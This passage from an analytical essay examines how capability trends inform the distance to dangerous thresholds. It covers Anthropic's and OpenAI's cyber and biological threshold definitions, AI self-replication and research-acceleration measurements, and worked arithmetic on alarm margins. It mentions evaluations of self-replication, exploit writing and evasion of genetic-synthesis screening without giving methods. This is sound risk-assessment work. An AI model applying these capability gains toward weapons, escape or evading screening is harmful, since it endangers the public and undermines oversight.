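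The speed-up grew about 17-fold in eleven months. METR's task horizons grow by about the same factor in a year at the fastest of its estimated rates, so this skill seems to have improved about as fast as general software ability, or slightly faster. The comparison is loose because speed-ups multiply. If two changes each make a program seven times faster, together they make it 49 times faster, so a model that finds just one more good change can score far higher. The task also has a fixed goal and an automatic check, which makes it much easier to train for than most research.

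Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic staff gave it also rose, from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The gain was steep but not strictly abrupt, because the starting rate was already well above zero. Another Claude model judged the results, the mix of tasks changed from month to month, and staff may have become better at choosing and describing problems for Claude.

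To test research judgement, Anthropic found 129 points in past projects at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that knew how the project had turned out then compared each suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, from five months later, 64% of the time. With so few cases, the 13-point gain is only about twice its standard error. Anthropic also chose points where the researchers had done badly, so 64% doesn't mean that the model usually has better judgement than they do.

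In a more ambitious experiment, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses.

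Scores have risen similarly on at least one public benchmark, CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

### From faster coding to faster research

If models have improved this much at research tasks, AI progress should be speeding up. Anthropic's staff are at least producing more code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

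Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code isn't necessarily better code. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Even a correct figure for one kind of work wouldn't apply to research as a whole. If coding takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

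1 / (1 − f + f/s)

With f at one half and s at 8, the result is about 1.8. Making the coding infinitely fast would raise it only to 2, because researchers spend the rest of their time waiting for experiments to run, checking results and deciding what to try next. As in the laboratory trial, large gains on some parts of the work add little overall until the slowest parts improve.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an outside assessment, is consistent with this arithmetic. It concludes that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly.

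Anthropic disagrees about how long the remaining parts will hold progress back. It argues that most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It also suggests that "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile problems, could be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. Its evidence for this is weak, because the test of next steps measures choices within a project and reveals little about how well models choose which projects to start.

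### Comparing the pace

We can put some of these results on a common scale by assuming that each success rate follows a sigmoid over time. On a sigmoid, the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), rises by a constant amount k each year. Two scores are enough to estimate k, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k years. For AISI's biology questions, the log odds rose from about −1.22 to 0.44 in three years, so k is about 0.55 and going from 10% to 90% would take eight years.

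| Measure | Source | Change | Time from 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | AISI | About 23% to 61%, 2022 to 2025 | 8 years |
| Self-replication tasks | AISI | Under 5% to over 60%, early 2023 to summer 2025 | About 3 years |
| Software tasks of an hour or more | AISI | Under 5% to over 40%, late 2023 to mid-2025 | About 3 years |
| Most open-ended tasks at Anthropic | Anthropic, with Claude as judge | 26% to 76%, six months to May 2026 | 1 year |

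Each figure is a rough estimate from two data points, but the differences are large. Biology knowledge rose gradually, while self-replication improved about as fast as ordinary software work. Anthropic's open-ended tasks show the fastest change, but on the weakest evidence, because the company chose the tasks, supplied the model and used a model from the same family to judge the results.

Part of the contrast comes from the mix of questions in the tests and the dates the measurements cover. AISI's biology questions range from general knowledge to experimental design, and scores on such a varied set tend to rise gradually. General progress also sped up during 2024, so a measurement that starts after that should show a faster rise than one that starts in 2022.

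Researchers measure persuasion as a shift in opinion rather than a rate of success, so it doesn't fit on this scale. Its slow growth with compute is well established. The jump between two versions of GPT-4o is also clear, but a single jump by one company isn't enough to show how often such gains occur.

There is even less evidence about practical success in biology. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would give a second data point. The number of procedural steps completed would probably be a better early warning than the completion rate, because the AI group got further even though hardly anyone in either group finished.

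## What does a general trend tell an assessor about the distance to a dangerous threshold?

An assessor can extend a general trend to estimate when models will reach a given index score or time horizon. To estimate how far models are from a dangerous threshold, the assessor would also have to know which score or time horizon is dangerous. But developers define their thresholds by what a model could do in the world, or help someone else do, rather than by either measure.

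### How developers write thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each kind of risk it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind, with no ready precedent.

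In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. For example, it might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can do either of these things:

- with suitable tools, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human intervention
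- devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal

OpenAI assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. The definitions of these levels may change, since OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework that month, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

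Neither definition contains a benchmark score. OpenAI chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, but it treats the automated tests as proxies and also relies on expert judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European rules, adds that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached it. For example, a model that can't write exploits can't meet the first Critical condition, but one that can write them may still fall short because it can't find the flaws to exploit.

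It is also hard to show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may later reveal more capability. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had, even without direct evidence. A better test could therefore change when stronger safeguards begin, even if the model stays the same.

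Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applies the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons to the model. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, produce and use novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

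An assessor can easily be less certain about where the threshold lies than about the trend, partly because the words "significantly help" are open to interpretation. Anthropic admits that on a very literal reading, many models already meet CB-2, because they make such teams generally more productive. It intends the threshold to mean a major change in what a group can do, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and it expects to revise the wording. It also finds it hard to be confident whether a model has reached CB-1, so it applied strong safeguards to Mythos Preview without settling the question. Baselines also differ between companies, with Anthropic measuring help relative to the tools available in 2023 and OpenAI's High threshold for biology using those of 2021.

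### When one skill is missing

Each of these outcomes takes several skills at once. Suppose that an attack requires four skills, that a model's success at each is independent of the others, and that it must succeed at all four. By the compounding rule from earlier, its chance of completing the attack is the product of the four success rates. In this invented example, three of the skills improve first and the fourth arrives later:

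| Stage | Three of the skills | Fourth skill | Average score | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% each | 2% | 53% | 0.7% |
| Three skills improve | 95% each | 2% | 72% | 1.7% |
| Fourth skill arrives | 95% each | 80% | 91% | 69% |

The average rises by about 19 points both times. The first rise leaves the model almost as harmless as before, while the second takes it from failing nearly every time to succeeding on most attempts. An assessor couldn't tell the two rises apart from the average alone, but could with a separate test of the fourth skill.

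Thresholds with alternative conditions are harder still to track, because a model can reach them by more than one route. If t_i is the date on which models become good enough at skill i, the threshold date is

T = min over routes of (max over the skills on that route of t_i)

A model crosses the threshold once it has every skill that any one route requires. Suppose models are 18 months from gaining the only skill missing from one route, and 10 and 12 months from gaining the two skills missing from another. The second route looks less advanced today, but models will complete it first, in 12 months. An assessor who watched only the first route would expect models to cross the threshold six months later than they will.

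Anthropic's reasons for placing Mythos Preview below the CB-2 threshold are consistent with this. The model was very good at drawing together published knowledge, and it nearly matched leading experts at designing biological sequences. It was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. In one trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible plans.

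Some skills can also get worse from one model to the next while others improve. Mythos Preview was significantly more capable overall than Claude Opus 4.6, but did worse on a test of evading the checks that suppliers make on orders for genetic material. If weak judgement still keeps models below CB-2, an assessor will find the remaining gap hard to measure, because automated tests can score factual knowledge far more easily than judgement.

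Whether a missing skill matters also depends on who is using the model. OpenAI's first Critical condition for cyber excludes human intervention, so the model must have every skill itself. CB-2 concerns help to a team, and an expert team might supply the judgement that the model lacks. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would give only limited help to groups that couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but is uncertain how much the model would speed up groups that already have the expertise.

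### What can hold a threshold back

Obstacles outside a model can keep it from reaching a dangerous threshold long after its test scores have risen. OpenAI notes, for example, that basic nuclear weapon design information is public, but building a working weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialized equipment. A model could answer every physics question correctly without removing any of these obstacles.

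Biological weapons pose a less extreme version of the same problem. Anthropic describes the work as prone to failure, with many bottleneck steps. It says that how much a model's measured help adds to real-world risk depends on hands-on laboratory knowledge, operational constraints and the difficulty of acquiring materials, all of which are hard to quantify. In the laboratory trial described in the previous section, beginners with AI completed the core tasks no more often than beginners without it, although models had already outscored experts on written questions.

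Poor reliability can keep a model below a cyber threshold. OpenAI's middle cyber tier under the European and Californian rules closely matches its High level, and one of the tier's examples is a model consistent enough to scale up damage or avoid discovery. A model that breaks into one network in five and sets off alarms in the other four might score fairly well on a test without defenders, but it would be much less useful to an attacker who needed to stay hidden.

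These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that a high test score means danger is close, but they don't justify assuming that it is far off. Trends in AI benchmarks don't measure the obstacles, which can weaken for reasons unrelated to the model. The second condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology is that a model connected to laboratory equipment completes the whole production process without human help. A beginner's clumsiness would then no longer matter, and progress towards that point depends on laboratory automation as well as on AI.

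### A worked margin

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that a threshold corresponds to a time horizon 16 times as long as the one the trend line gives today, and that horizons double every 4.7 months, AISI's estimate for cyber tasks. Sixteen is four doublings, so the trend line reaches the threshold in 18.8 months. A model that is ahead of the trend has already used up some of that time:

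months left = d × log₂(M) − lead

Here d is the doubling time in months, M is the ratio of the threshold to the trend's present level, and the lead is how many months the model is ahead of trend. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the cyber trend, and possibly as many as 13. A lead of 7 months would leave 11.8 months before the threshold, and a lead of 13 would leave 5.8. With the 13-month lead, a model could cross the threshold before the next assessment if the developer assesses its models every six months.

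| Lead over trend | Threshold 8 times the trend level | 16 times | 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 months | 18.8 months | 23.5 months |
| 7 months | 7.1 months | 11.8 months | 16.5 months |
| 13 months | 1.1 months | 5.8 months | 10.5 months |

These figures only illustrate the method, because they come from different measures. AISI's doubling time describes task length, while Epoch's lead comes from an index of benchmark scores. Nobody has established what time horizon would correspond to the Critical threshold or to any other developer's threshold.

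The table shows that an assessor who can't tell whether the threshold is 8 or 32 times the present level is uncertain by 9.4 months about when models will reach it, even with a perfect forecast of the trend. The formula also assumes that later models improve at the old pace from the new, higher level. If the jump marked the start of a faster trend, with horizons doubling every 3 months, the 11.8 months would shrink to about 7.5.

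A developer can use the same arithmetic in reverse to decide when to raise an alarm. To have six months left after a 13-month lead, it needs a margin of 19 months, or just over four doublings. It would therefore have to raise the alarm when the trend reached about one sixteenth of the threshold. For a threshold of a 40-hour horizon, that would be at about two and a half hours, when the typical model would still fail nearly all the tasks of concern.

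### How developers use trends

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used general progress to decide when to test. They called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months' worth of improvements from post-training and similar methods. In the forty-domain example, each skill went from 10% to 90% over a threefold rise in compute, so a dangerous skill that steep could make that entire gain between two assessments. The schedule made sense if dangerous skills improve gradually with scale.

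Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. Under the older versions, it had to decide which safety level each model required. It must still say whether a model has crossed its thresholds, but it now puts more weight on regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from all its models. When it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must explain how the new model changes the assessment. If the company takes that phrase to mean overall capability, the rule might not cover a model whose only large gain was in one dangerous domain.

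Assessors still use trends, partly because they have run short of other hard evidence. Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most concrete tests, so the company had to look for acceleration in the trend, a method it calls "highly noisy and backward-looking", and ask its own staff about the model's strengths and weaknesses, which it considers a subjective method.

For automated AI research, the general trend comes close to measuring the dangerous threshold directly. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. One of OpenAI's two Critical conditions for AI self-improvement is similar, but requires several months of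 progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The calculation in an earlier section supports this, since a doubling in the pace of Epoch's index would take about five months to stand out from the existing trend.

OpenAI also uses forecasts to start preparations early. Its framework lets it review a model during development if it forecasts a severe risk. It begins work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal decision. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December 2025, OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

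That was a sensible use of two data points, because preparing too early does far less harm than preparing too late. OpenAI could prepare without knowing exactly when a model would reach High. Such warnings can still come only shortly before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI gave a similar warning about biology in June 2025 and, according to Axios, rated ChatGPT Agent as High the following month.

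Google DeepMind sets early-warning levels, the alert thresholds described in the first section, below its critical levels. By the reasoning in the worked example, the gap between the two should allow for both the largest jump a new model might plausibly make and the time until the next test. A gap based on the average rate of progress would be too small when a new model makes an unusually large jump, which is the case that matters most.

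### What regulators ask for

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a set of probabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary under the Code. Its tiers describe outcomes, often in the same words as High and Critical, so to estimate when a model will reach the next tier, OpenAI has to forecast every skill needed for at least one route to that outcome.

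There is no standard method for estimating the distance to a dangerous threshold from a general trend. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim review by 75 experts, found no consensus on how to predict progress even in general capabilities. Forecasts of loss and index scores have since been accurate over short periods, but they don't help much when a tier depends on a skill models still lack. A range of dates would still be useful to a regulator if it came with the reasons for it, because the regulator could later check which assumption had failed.

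In June 2026, Anthropic proposed requiring some AI developers to publish risk reports at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have large revenues or research budgets. Anthropic also wants regulators to move eventually from compute limits to capability limits, because developers will probably need less compute over time to make a dangerous model.

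In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An assessment before training has to rely on forecasts and results from earlier models, because the new model doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a less demanding process that requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Reviews at each stage give the company a chance to catch an unexpected gain before more people can use the model.

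### Setting limits by loss

The most ambitious proposal for using a general measure is in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It argues that developers should agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not exceed them until they can understand and monitor their models better. On OpenAI's internal codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models with losses below 0.8 showed powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and maths.

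Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today". He also says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He proposes using loss to decide when developers should stop and look for danger, which doesn't require identifying the danger from the loss. This use is more defensible than estimating the distance to a particular threshold.

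Even so, an assessor who relied on loss alone could miss dangerous gains. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. Yet GPT-5.5, released more than a year after GPT-4.5, was well above AISI's trend for hacking. Most of the progress between those two models came from post-training, which Pachocki acknowledges loss doesn't capture.

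The size of the next step is also unclear, because nobody knows the irreducible loss, the floor below which loss cannot fall. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the reducible loss. If it were 0.40, the same fall would remove only 19%. Pachocki warns that small improvements in loss will correspond to larger leaps in ability as models approach this floor. Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because they train and test on different data. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* therefore proposes using loss alongside other evaluations. Its proposed rules for passing the first limit focus on whether people can monitor a model.

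### What each signal would miss

An assessor can watch a general index, an index for one domain, or tests of the separate skills that a threshold requires.

| Signal | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| General index | Changes in the overall pace | A leap in one dangerous domain |
| Domain index | A sudden jump across tests in that domain | One missing skill, or a skill without a benchmark |
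| Tests of separate skills | Which known skills are still missing | A new route, or a failure to combine the skills |

GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities rose sharply while its general score stayed close to trend, which shows the risk of relying on a general index. A company that tested for cyber risk only after an unusually large rise in general ability would not have tested it. The index is more useful for deciding how often to test, because assessments need to be closer together when general progress is faster.

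A domain index would have been a better guide to Mythos Preview, which stood out more on Epoch AI's cyber index than on its public general one. But a domain index is still an overall score, so it has the same weakness as the average in the four-skill example. It can also rest on very little evidence, because Epoch requires results on only two benchmarks within a domain, compared with four for the general index. Epoch also warns that its cyber index may lag behind updates to the general one. Its domain indices cover only maths, software engineering and cyber, so an assessor of biological risk needs another source.

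Tests of separate skills most closely match the way developers write thresholds, and they can show which skill is holding a model back. But they depend on someone having listed the right skills, and they can understate a model's ability when testers use poor tools or prompts. Anthropic admits that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. A model that passes every separate test might still fail to combine the skills, so assessors also need tests of the whole task. These take time to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, nearly all of the 5.8 months left in the worked example after a 13-month lead.
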